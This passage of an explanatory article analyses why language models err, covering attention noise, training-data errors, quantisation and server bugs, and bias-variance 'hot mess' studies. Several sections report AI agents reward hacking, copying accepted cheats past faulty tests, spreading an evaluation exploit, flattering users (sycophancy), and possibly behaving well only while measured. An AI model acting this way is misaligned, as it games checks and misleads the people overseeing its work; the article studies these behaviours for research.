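Researchers should therefore examine the first error separately and measure how uncertain the model was at that point. Uncertainty measured at later errors can be misleading. *Pigeonholing* also found that models became more confident after seeing an answer in the context, even a wrong one, so a copied guess can look like a confident error.

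Correcting item 9 and letting the model continue from there would show how much that error affected later items. If the later errors mostly disappear, the bad guess caused them. If they return, something else must be the cause, perhaps the length of the text or the instruction having less influence. A list whose first error is at item 14 would be better evidence for loss of focus, provided item 14 is no harder than the earlier items.

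## Which errors come from neither guessing nor loss of focus?

Language models add two numbers less accurately as the numbers get longer, even though they have everything they need to do the sum. The digits are in the prompt, the instruction is one short line, and the model can explain the method. Hou and colleagues found a sharp drop in accuracy on tasks like this but did not establish the mechanism.

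Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that such errors come from computational noise. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design built around attention. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that attention is slightly inaccurate at every step, and that the inaccuracies add up over a long input until the model writes a wrong token.

### Small errors that add up

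At each step of an addition, the model needs one digit from each number and a carry. Ideally, attention would put all its weight on those three items. Raju and Netrapalli suppose that the other digits also get a little weight. This makes the combined information slightly wrong, and the error grows with the number of irrelevant digits.

A small discrepancy in the model's internal result doesn't change the output. The result is a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in space, and each token has its own point. In the simplified model, the output is the token whose point is nearest to the result. If the right digit is 7 and the result is slightly off, 7 is still the nearest token, and writing it down discards the discrepancy. Raju and Netrapalli think this is why models are almost perfect on short tasks. The model writes a wrong digit only when the result is far enough off that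 another token is nearer.

One wrong digit spoils the whole sum, so they look at the largest discrepancy that occurs anywhere in an answer. They make four assumptions about it:

1. On a given task, the model behaves like a small transformer whose parameters differ slightly from those of one that never errs.
2. The model writes a wrong token exactly when the discrepancy exceeds a fixed threshold.
3. The discrepancy can point in *q* directions, roughly one for each plausible wrong token. Its size in each direction follows a bell curve centred on zero.
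4. The typical size of the discrepancy grows in proportion to the task length *c*.

The fourth assumption needs justifying, because errors often cancel. A hundred errors of equal size typically add up to only about ten times one of them if they are independent, but to a hundred times if they all go in the same direction. Raju and Netrapalli expect a total closer to the latter, since a long number reuses the same ten digits and the model may mishandle every 7 in the same way.

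### Two parameters

From these assumptions they derive the chance that an answer of length *c* is entirely right:

accuracy = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and γ is the incomplete gamma function, which takes only part of the integral that defines Γ. The noise rate is *r*, and *rc*² is the ratio of the average squared discrepancy at length *c* to the squared threshold. If *r* is 0.0001, this ratio is 1 at length 100.

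With two error directions (*q* = 2), the formula becomes much simpler:

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²))

This is the chance that a point scattered around the centre of a circle lands inside it, when the scatter widens as the task gets longer. The table compares it with the accuracy that results from independent errors at a constant rate of 0.46% per step. The two are equal at length 100.

| Task length | Attention noise, *r* = 0.0001 | Independent errors |
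|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |
| 2,000 | 0.25% | 0.01% |

Noise lowers accuracy less than independent errors do on short tasks, more on moderately long ones, and less again on very long ones. On very long tasks, *x* is small and 1 − exp(−*x*) is close to *x*, so accuracy approaches 1/(*rc*²), and doubling the length divides it by four. With independent errors, doubling the length squares the accuracy, which eventually shrinks it much faster.

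For any *q*, the same approximation makes accuracy fall as *c*^(−*q*). The paper's main text gives an exponent twice as large, which for *q* = 2 would divide accuracy by 16 each time *c* doubles. That exponent doesn't follow from the formula, and the paper's appendix gives the smaller one.

### Eight tasks and one failure

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on about 200,000 prompts with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, usually with 200 prompts at each length. The eight tasks were:

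- reversing a list
- a chain of multiply-and-add steps
- choosing non-adjacent numbers with the largest sum
- the Tower of Hanoi puzzle
- ordinary addition
- addition by a prescribed method
- binary addition
- multiplication by 7,869

The formula matched the measured accuracy well in almost all of the 24 combinations of task and model. Based on the fitted values, accuracy on the multiply-and-add chains falls to half at about 50 steps for DeepSeek R1, 100 for Flash and 200 for Pro.

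In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Shojaee and colleagues reported in 2025 that models' accuracy collapses when the puzzle exceeds a certain size, and suggested that the models' reasoning had collapsed. Raju and Netrapalli put an explicit rule for every move in the prompt, so the models had nothing to plan. Accuracy still collapsed, following the curve that the formula predicts.

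The formula overestimated Flash's accuracy at reversing short lists, and it failed completely for Pro on ordinary addition, where the errors followed an erratic pattern. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro used different methods for numbers of different lengths, which would break the first assumption. When they prescribed a single digit-by-digit method, Pro's results did follow the curve, but the fitted *q* was 0.56, which is hard to interpret as a number of directions.

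A good fit also doesn't show that attention is the source of the noise. Raju and Netrapalli didn't measure attention in any of the models, and any process whose largest error grows with length, and matters only beyond a threshold, would produce a similar curve. The data don't settle the fourth assumption either. A version in which the errors are independent and partly cancel fits equally well on average. Raju and Netrapalli rejected it mainly because it gives larger values of *q* that are harder to interpret.

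They came closer to testing the mechanism with a new prompt for multiplication. If a model mixes up digits, labelling each one should help, so they had Flash rewrite the numbers as polynomials, in which a power of *x* marks each digit's place. The fitted length at which Flash's accuracy falls to half rose from about 8 digits to 17, compared with 12 for Pro with the ordinary prompt. This supports the idea that the digits interfere with one another, although the new prompt also made Flash write out more intermediate results and told it to check two steps carefully.

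Missing knowledge is a poor explanation for these errors, whatever the source of the noise. Several of the prompts contained the whole method, and the same models carried it out almost perfectly on short inputs. Software could read about 99% of the answers in the format the prompts required, so the models hadn't lost the instruction either. The errors somewhat resemble attention dilution, because any weight on the wrong digits leaves less for the rest of the input. But here the model loses precision about the data while still carrying out the right task.

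Raju and Netrapalli add that temperature plays no role in their analysis, because the discrepancy arises before the decoder draws a token. That is right for a single token but less convincing for a whole answer, since all three models reasoned in writing first, and sampling a different token during that reasoning changes the text that the model uses later.

### Errors in the training text

A model can also repeat an error from its training text. Kalai and colleagues list this cause as "garbage in, garbage out". Their theorem doesn't cover it because they assume that the training text has no errors.

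One documented case is "vegetative electron microscopy", a scientific-sounding name for a nonexistent technique. According to Gizmodo's *A scanning error created a fake science term*, it may come from a 1959 paper on bacterial cell walls, if software read across two columns as though they were one. Researchers at Queensland University of Technology found that GPT-3 produced the term and older models did not. They think models picked it up from Common Crawl, a free collection of text from billions of web pages, according to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*. Claude 3.5 has also produced the term.

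A model that has learned such a term may be sure of it, so semantic entropy may not flag the error. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces some errors of this kind, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, but developers are unlikely to target an error nobody has noticed. Even a known term is awkward to filter out, because a keyword filter would also remove articles explaining that the term is nonsense, as the Australian research centre ADM+S points out.

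A chatbot can also pick up false text from a web search. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake* describes "bixonimania", an eye condition that the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team made up. ChatGPT might have suggested it to someone with sore, itchy eyes. Asking the chatbot again with search turned off would help show whether such a claim came from training.

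### Tokens and hard problems

DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's assistant all miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", with some answers as high as 7. Models receive the word as a few tokens instead of separate letters. Kalai and colleagues think this way of representing words matters more than whether the question was unlike anything in the training text, because a reasoning model got the count right.

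"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses trigram models to show how a representation can force errors. These models, dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model can use only the words "out of", so it can't tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If half the sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it has learned from.

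Other questions have a definite answer that nobody can compute in time. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking a model to decrypt a message. Suppose the cipher has no known weakness and uses a 128-bit key. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and a computer that tried a billion billion per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. A model that writes a plausible message anyway is guessing, but looking up more facts would not help it, and the right response is "I don't know".

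### Unclear questions and wrong answer keys

Some errors come from ambiguous questions. Isaac Newton was born on 25 December 1642 by the calendar England used at the time, and on 4 January 1643 by the modern one. A list of scientists ordered by birth year could give either year, and a checker that accepts only 1642 would count 1643 as an error. A careful assistant might ask which calendar the user wants, but Kalai and colleagues observe that right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for asking.

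The answer key can be wrong too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one deliberately faulty test that correct code would fail. In one condition, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, which a score based only on passed tests would have counted as failures.

### Rounding and faulty servers

The same model can behave differently depending on how a company or user runs it. Many people save memory by storing a model's parameters at lower precision, which is called quantisation. A four-bit code can represent only 16 levels, so most parameters shift slightly.

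*Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (Oladri, Priya and Wu, 2026) compared 30,000 outputs from five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, at three levels of numerical precision. Accuracy never fell by more than 3.1 points, but the types of error changed. When Llama 3.2-3B was quantized to four bits, the share of its wrong answers that skipped necessary steps rose from 44% to 78%. The share in which one early error spread through otherwise correct reasoning fell from 15.8% to almost zero.

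The second figure, for spreading errors, is doubtful. A language model sorted the errors, and when Oladri and colleagues checked its sorting with another model, the two agreed on none of the 36 cases of a spreading error but about 81% of the cases of skipped steps, so the figure for skipped steps is more reliable.

Rounding also affects models at full precision, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds 0.4 and 0.4 first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101 after rounding. On a server, the order of the additions can depend on how the software groups users' requests.

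In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) use a recipe to illustrate how rounding can change a model's output. Suppose that after "sugar, flour, and", the model gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. Rounding can swap their ranking, and the rest of the text may then diverge. The paper cites tests by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature zero. Engineers can prevent this variation by fixing the order in which the computer adds numbers, though this usually slows the model somewhat.

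When two birth years are almost tied, the model is already uncertain about the year, and rounding only determines which one it writes. But a tie between two ways of starting a proof may involve no uncertainty about any fact.

Outright bugs can do more damage. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025:

- **Wrong servers.** The system sent some short requests to servers configured for very long contexts. This affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour.
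- **Stray characters.** A misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer.
- **A missing token.** A fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results and dropped the likeliest token altogether.

The third bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, so a user might mistake the errors for guessing. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

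### Wrong outputs that earn a reward

Training can favour a wrong output. In a harmless case from 2026, versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) recounts OpenAI's explanation. The company had built a reward model, a program that scores outputs during training, to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality. It gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned such creatures. The models learned to mention them, and OpenAI used their outputs to train further models, which strengthened the tendency.

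The same process can reward models for agreeing with the user, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy. Vaid attributes it to training on the preferences of human evaluators. If a user writes, "I'm sure Marie Curie was born in 1876," a sycophantic model agrees, even though it would have answered 1867 to a neutral question. Asking the neutral question is important for distinguishing sycophancy from ignorance, because a model that doesn't know the year might reasonably defer to a user who seems to know it.

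Coding agents can earn a reward by exploiting flaws in the tests that grade them, which is called reward hacking. Rogero describes an audit in which Cursor, which makes a code editor, examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of programming problems. A second model judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. When cheating succeeds during training, the reward makes future cheating more likely.

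Forgetting the rules doesn't explain reward hacking well. In 2025, the evaluator METR found reward hacking in 80% of attempts, both with its original prompt and when it added "Please do not cheat". The rate was 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended, and 70% when it said "Please do not reward hack". Rogero also reports that agents sometimes mention such an instruction in their written reasoning and break it anyway.

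Code that cheats in this way passes the test. It is an error only because it breaks the instruction and often fails to do what the user needs.

### Cheats that spread

Vaid's experiments with the faulty test show that an agent can also learn to cheat from its context. The 17 experiments involved more than 20,000 agents, which were told not to write code that cheated to pass the test. Of the agents that worked alone using GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% did it anyway.

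Other agents worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' code, labeled "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, 33% of the agents cheated even though the record was empty and there was nothing to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When the instructions included that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated when it was left out.

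The copying has two likely causes. The word "accepted" may act as permission, and the record also supplies a method that works when every honest solution fails. Vaid separated these causes by changing only the cheat's label. When a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so permission matters. But most agents still copied the cheat, which suggests that the working example matters too. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

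The effect seems to depend on what is in the context. On a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. This resembles self-conditioning, but agents copied a cheat somewhat more often when the record attributed it to a teammate (84 of 84) than when the same code appeared as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84).

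Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. When the team had one cheater and the record did not show that the cheat had been accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. When the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in every case, so copying is not inevitable. Other Claude models may be less reliable, since Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

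A Google DeepMind run suggests that the same thing can happen when nothing is planted. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), 100 agents were working on 71 open problems when one of them found a way to exploit the evaluation system. The exploit spread through a shared library of successful submissions and later through messages between agents. Some agents objected, while others were reluctant at first but then adopted it. DeepMind attributes their change to competitive pressure, but without a comparison run it is hard to tell how much came from that pressure and how much from seeing a cheat accepted.

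## What do repeated runs of the same question show?

Asking a model the same question many times, each time in a new conversation, shows which of its errors recur. If it gives the same wrong birth year for a little-known chemist, say 1843, in all 30 runs, the error is systematic (bias). If it gives eight different wrong years across those runs, much of the error is scatter (variance).

In January 2026, Hägele and colleagues used this split to study AI safety. A capable model with a wrong goal should fail in the same direction every time, whereas a model that is a "hot mess" should fail unpredictably. The phrase comes from a 2023 blog post by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, who suggested that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. He based this on a survey in which a handful of respondents ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models.

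### Splitting an error into two parts

The split is easiest to follow with squared errors. If a question has four options and A is right, we can write the correct answer as (1, 0, 0, 0) and a run that chooses B as (0, 1, 0, 0). The run's error is the squared distance between the two, which is 1² + 1² = 2 for any wrong option and 0 for the right one.

Suppose a model chooses A in half of its runs and B in the other half. Its error is 1 on average. Its average answer is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), which lies at a squared distance of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 from the correct answer. That is the squared bias. Each run also lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from the average answer, and that is the variance. The two parts add up to the error:

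error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, so it is 0.5 here. For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the total variance by the total error.

| What the model chooses over many runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Each of the three wrong options equally often | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
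| Each of the four options equally often | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| The right option half the time, otherwise one fixed wrong option | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The right option 90% of the time, otherwise one fixed wrong option | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

When a model guesses evenly among the three wrong options, two thirds of its error still counts as bias, because its average answer is far from the right one. Errors caused by pure ignorance can therefore look mostly systematic.

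The last row is just as easy to misread, because error-incoherence describes the make-up of a model's errors, not how often it makes them. If a model always gives the same wrong answer when it gets a question wrong, its error-incoherence equals its accuracy. Such a model scores 0.9 if it is right nine times out of ten, although its behaviour is quite steady.

### Longer reasoning and more scatter

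Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were leading reasoning models in summer 2025, and the open Qwen3 family. The models answered graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and questions about their attitudes to safety, such as whether they would accept being disconnected. They also worked as agents on SWE-bench, where they had to fix real software bugs.

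The researchers ran each model at least 30 times on every question or task. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they ran each question three times with each of ten random sets of solved examples, so part of the variance comes from changes in the prompt. For the software tasks, they recorded which unit tests the agent's code passed. A unit test that passes in 24 of 30 runs has an error of 0.2, of which 0.16 is variance.

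Error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer on average. It also rose with the number of actions an agent took. On one of the most variable questions, about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every run.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this pattern. The researchers therefore split each question's runs at the median length and compared the shorter half with the longer half. Error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half, although average accuracy was similar.

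Two sets of runs can be equally accurate but differ in how much of their error is bias and how much is variance. Suppose the short runs always get one question right and always give the same wrong answer to another, while the long runs get each question right half the time. Both sets are 50% accurate, but bias makes up all the error in the short runs and only half the error in the long runs, where the rest is variance.

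The comparison still doesn't show that long reasoning causes scatter. According to *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, long plausible arguments may be able to justify more answers to many questions than short ones can. The result would then come from the questions, whichever model answered them. A model might also reason for longer on runs where it happens to hit a difficulty.

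Changing the reasoning budget is a better test of the effect of length, and it gave a different result. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues think that a larger budget gives models more chance to backtrack and correct themselves. This benefit may have a limit. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) describes an experiment in which Ghosal and colleagues forced a model to continue past its natural stopping point, which made its answers more varied and less accurate.

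Differences in difficulty are a particular problem in studies of agents. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites work by Mehtiyev and Assunção, who found that the link between long runs and failure largely reversed once they controlled for difficulty. Their work concerned how often agents fail, not how much their failures vary, but it shows why it matters to compare runs of the same question.

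### Do larger models scatter more?

As the Qwen3 models got larger, their error-incoherence fell on easy MMLU questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest group, though that trend was noisy. Larger models had less bias and less variance, but on hard questions their variance shrank more slowly than their bias. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, while Llama 3's error-incoherence did not rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

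Part of this pattern comes from the measure. The paper's main results use logarithms of probabilities instead of squared distances. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found that this version can make an accurate model look highly incoherent. The logarithmic version averages the runs by multiplying the probabilities they give each option and taking a root. When a run picks one option, the calculation gives each of the others a probability of 10⁻¹². If eight of nine runs pick A and one picks B, the result is about 0.05 for A and 2 × 10⁻¹¹ for B. After rescaling, the average answer is almost exactly A. If A is right, the bias is almost zero and the one wrong run counts entirely as variance.

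Graham and colleagues used the original paper's code to score some invented sets of nine answers. The last column below shows the results of the squared-error formula for the same answers.

| Right answer | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Error-incoherence, logarithms | Error-incoherence, squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
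| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

The squared-error version separates the cases better, but it also gives a high score to the model that is right eight times out of nine. The problem applies most directly to the open models, whose runs each ended in a single letter. In the main results for the commercial models, each run gave a probability for every option.

Graham and colleagues then reanalysed the answers of all three open families to the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions. They used four other measures, including how often two runs disagree and how often a run departs from the model's most common answer. All four fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025) also found that larger models were more consistent. Models with 2 to 8 billion parameters typically gave consistent answers to 50–80% of questions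 over ten repetitions at low temperature, and models with 50 to 80 billion were much more consistent.

A model's answers can become more consistent while its error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, rises. Suppose a small model always gives the same wrong answer to five questions. It gets another five right 80% of the time and otherwise gives one fixed wrong answer to each. Its total squared error is 12, of which 1.6 (13%) is variance. A larger model always gives the same wrong answer to one of the first five questions and always gets the other four right. It gets the second five right 90% of the time. Its total squared error is 3, of which 0.9 (30%) is variance. The larger model changes its answers less often, but its error-incoherence is higher because its consistent errors fell by a larger proportion than its variance.

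This objection is weaker against the finding about reasoning length. Models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest. Lower accuracy tends to reduce error-incoherence, but measured error-incoherence was higher on those questions.

Wrong answer keys could also affect the results on model size. Hägele and colleagues assume that all the keys are correct, but if a key is wrong, a model that always gives the true answer appears consistently mistaken. Such cases would make up a growing share of errors as models improved, especially on easy questions. That may be one reason error-incoherence fell on easy questions.

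### A model trained to move downhill

Hägele and colleagues studied the effect of model size under controlled conditions by training small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The surface here was a bowl in four dimensions. Each transformer received its current position as digits and wrote the next step. The researchers then let it take 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points.

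Larger models ended up closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably. Error-incoherence also rose with the number of steps, though the smallest models eventually got stuck, which limited their variance.

The experiment used greedy decoding, so the variance came from different starting points and not from repeated runs of the same problem. At each step the model saw only its current position, so the context did not grow. Variance can therefore build up over a long task even when the model isn't losing track of an instruction far back in its context, because small errors move the model to positions from which it makes further errors.

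### Averaging and voting

Averaging several answers reduces variance. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. As statistical theory predicts, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. For example, averaging four answers reduces a variance of 0.16 to 0.04. Averaging is harder with an agent, which often can't undo an action and try again.

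Users usually take a vote instead, a method called self-consistency. Voting can amplify a model's bias toward a wrong answer. If a model has a 40% chance of giving the right answer and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, a vote over 65 runs is right only about 5% of the time. If the chance is 60%, the vote is right about 95% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered small models' expected accuracy on most of the hard science problems tested.

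The accuracy of voting also depends on whether the wrong answers agree. In an example from *Which Answers Agree?* (2026), 12 of the responses are wrong. The expected accuracy of a vote is 20.5% if those 12 all give the same answer and 97.8% if they give 12 different answers.

Reasoning seems to make a model's wrong answers match more often. Althoubi ran Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on five sets of questions, eight times each, with reasoning switched on or off. Since the parameters stayed the same, differences in training could not affect the comparison. The chance that two wrong answers to the same question matched was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, typically by about 13 percentage points. It was still higher among only the questions that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning.

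This need not contradict the finding that longer reasoning brings more scatter, because the studies measured different things. Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning and looked only at wrong answers. Error-incoherence also counts switching between right and wrong answers. If a model answers a question correctly in half its runs and gives the same wrong answer in the rest, its errors match perfectly, but its error-incoherence is 0.5.

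Voting did not become less useful overall. Reasoning also cut, from 37% to 14%, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right, so matching errors could mislead the vote on fewer problems.

### Failing every time, in different ways

Repeated runs often show which tasks an agent can do and which it can't. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), a coding agent attempted 150 tasks eight times each. It succeeded every time on 77 tasks, failed every time on 28 and had mixed results on 45. The 28 tasks it always failed account for somewhat more than half of its failed runs.

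If researchers record only success or failure, a task that an agent never completes counts entirely as bias, even if the agent fails differently each time. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) found that agents sometimes repeat the same failing plan, but failed runs resemble each other less than successful runs do. The unit-test scores that Hägele and colleagues used capture some of this variety, but two quite different programs can fail the same tests.

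*MortarBench* (2026), a test of agents that process mortgage applications, gave models two versions of the documents behind each question. Depending on the model, an error on the second version was 3 to 10.7 times as likely after an error on the first as after a correct answer. The paper concludes that false beliefs, rather than random variation, cause the overwhelming majority of errors.

Repeated errors on the same question don't by themselves show that a model has a false belief, because questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a model never errs on 80% of questions and errs at random half the time on the rest. If it gets a question wrong once, the chance that it errs on the next run of that question is 50%. If it gets the question right, the chance is about 5.6%, because the question was probably an easy one. An error is therefore about nine times as likely after an error as after a correct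 answer, even though the model has no false beliefs. To detect a false belief, researchers would have to check whether the model gives the same wrong answer for the same reason.

Some variation between runs comes from unclear task instructions. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that clearer instructions made agents more reliable, though the agents could still follow different plans on different runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that runs diverge early and that small differences grow over the later steps, so longer runs vary more. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) attributes some failures to random choices that gradually take an agent away from a method that works.

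### Newer models

Graham and colleagues tested 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5. Even a coherent model might vary its answers when a question has several reasonable readings or when it has no preference between the options. To exclude such variation, the researchers wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or a clear answer, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. Each model answered every question 20 times, and a language model grouped the answers into positions that no single speaker could sincerely hold together.

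The models usually kept to one position, doing so in all 20 answers on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. Models that researchers had trained on narrow bad habits were much less consistent. One version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code described itself as five incompatible characters when asked who it was.

These runs are not a replication of the experiments by Hägele and colleagues, because the questions were easy by design and most of the models that could reason had reasoning switched off. The results suggest that some of the variation in answers to the older safety questions may have come from unclear wording or indifference. The evidence that error-incoherence rises with reasoning length still comes mainly from the commercial models of summer 2025.

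### The debate over the "hot mess"

The paper drew sharp criticism on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objected that the paper names a technical ratio after an everyday idea. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence of almost 1, although it hardly ever errs. RobertM also argued that the results on model size were mixed at best and provided little evidence about superintelligent systems.

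Another objection was that a model can fail consistently because it lacks ability or because it has a different aim, and the bias calculation gives the same number either way. In the optimiser experiment, the small models missed the lowest point because they were unable to reach it. A fall in bias as models grow may therefore mean only that they have become more capable.

The researchers accepted some of this. One replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for safety. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe an "inconsistent relationship" between a model's intelligence and its error-incoherence. They still call the rise in error-incoherence on longer tasks their most robust finding. They also answered that a scheming model, one with hidden aims, would produce bias because it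 would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. But RobertM's worry was that such a model might behave well while anyone was measuring it.

Harder tasks don't necessarily raise the share of error that is random. A commenter called the main result trivial, arguing that harder tasks lead to more mistakes and a wrong aim has no reason to become more common, so the random share must rise. But mistakes are not always random: in Ding's data, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of the graduate-level science questions for every person who ran them. The random share can also fall as mistakes increase. If a model goes from being right 90% of the time, with one fixed wrong answer, to guessing evenly among four options, the random share of its error drops from 0.9 to 0.5.

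Varying one's behaviour can be the best policy, as in games where a predictable player loses, so variance isn't always a sign of error in an agent. But that doesn't justify switching between answers to a question that has only one right answer.

A separate post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the measure combines failures that need different remedies:

- **"Agent Lost The Plot."** The model took in the relevant information early on, but that information lost its influence over thousands of tokens of work.
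- **"Agent Didn't Break Fourth Wall."** The model never had the information, because it did not ask a question or make a check that would have revealed the danger.
- **"Constitutional gap."** The model had the information and took it into account, but acted wrongly because its values were badly calibrated for that kind of case.

The post predicts, without offering data, that losing the plot causes most of the measured incoherence, since the other two failures should not depend much on length. This prediction fits the multiple-choice results poorly because a short question gives the model little to lose track of, although its own reasoning could still distract it from the question. The post's list of failures is mainly about harmful actions and leaves out the ordinary case of a model that guesses because it doesn't know the answer.

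### Why the split doesn't identify a cause

Hägele and colleagues say they did not explore what causes error-incoherence to rise. The split describes patterns of error, and either pattern can result from guessing or from losing track of the task.

In the list of scientists, a model that is unsure of the chemist's birth year may write a different year each time, which is variance. If it strongly favours a round year such as 1850, the same lack of knowledge produces bias. Loss of focus can also produce either one. The model may stop following the instruction to omit doubtful names at item 14 in only some runs, which is variance, or a list of that length may make it stop there every time, which is bias.

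Error-incoherence also depends on the decoder's settings. Suppose a model gives one wrong year a score of 2, the right year 1 and another wrong year 0. By the squared-error formula, error-incoherence is 0 under greedy decoding, 0.32 at temperature 1 and 0.44 at temperature 2, even though the model's knowledge is the same in all three cases.

Repeated runs can show how much of the error depends on the particular run. This helps someone decide whether to ask again, since another run may correct an error that varies between runs but will probably repeat a systematic one. Finding the cause requires changing something other than the random draw, such as the facts in the prompt or the position of the instruction.

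## How can experiments separate the causes?

Two hypothetical models, U and F, each get the same 100 requests for a scientist's birth year. Model U (for "uncertain") always answers with a birth year, but it is right only 60% of the time. Model F (for "focus") has learned every birth year, but 40% of the time it follows a different task and gives the year of death. Both models therefore answer 60 of the 100 requests correctly.

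The score can't tell them apart, but changes to the prompt can. In this illustration each change works perfectly:

| Prompt | Model U | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 60 | 60 |
| Request with the birth year supplied | 100 | 60 |
| Request with the task restated | 60 | 100 |

Real models may have both problems. Suppose a third model follows the task 80% of the time and knows 75% of the years, so it also scores 60. Supplying the year raises its score to 80, and restating the task raises it to 75. The two gains add up to only 35 of the 40 points the model was missing, because in 5% of cases it needs both changes.

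A supplied fact can also remind a model of its task. The line "Marie Curie was born in 1867" shows model F that the user wants a birth year, so it might help F too in cases less simple than this example.

### Errors on easy questions

Psychologists face a similar problem when they study simple choices, such as which of two lights is brighter. Errors that come from uncertainty disappear as the choice gets easier. But people also make errors on very easy trials, perhaps because they looked away. The share of trials on which this happens is called the lapse rate.

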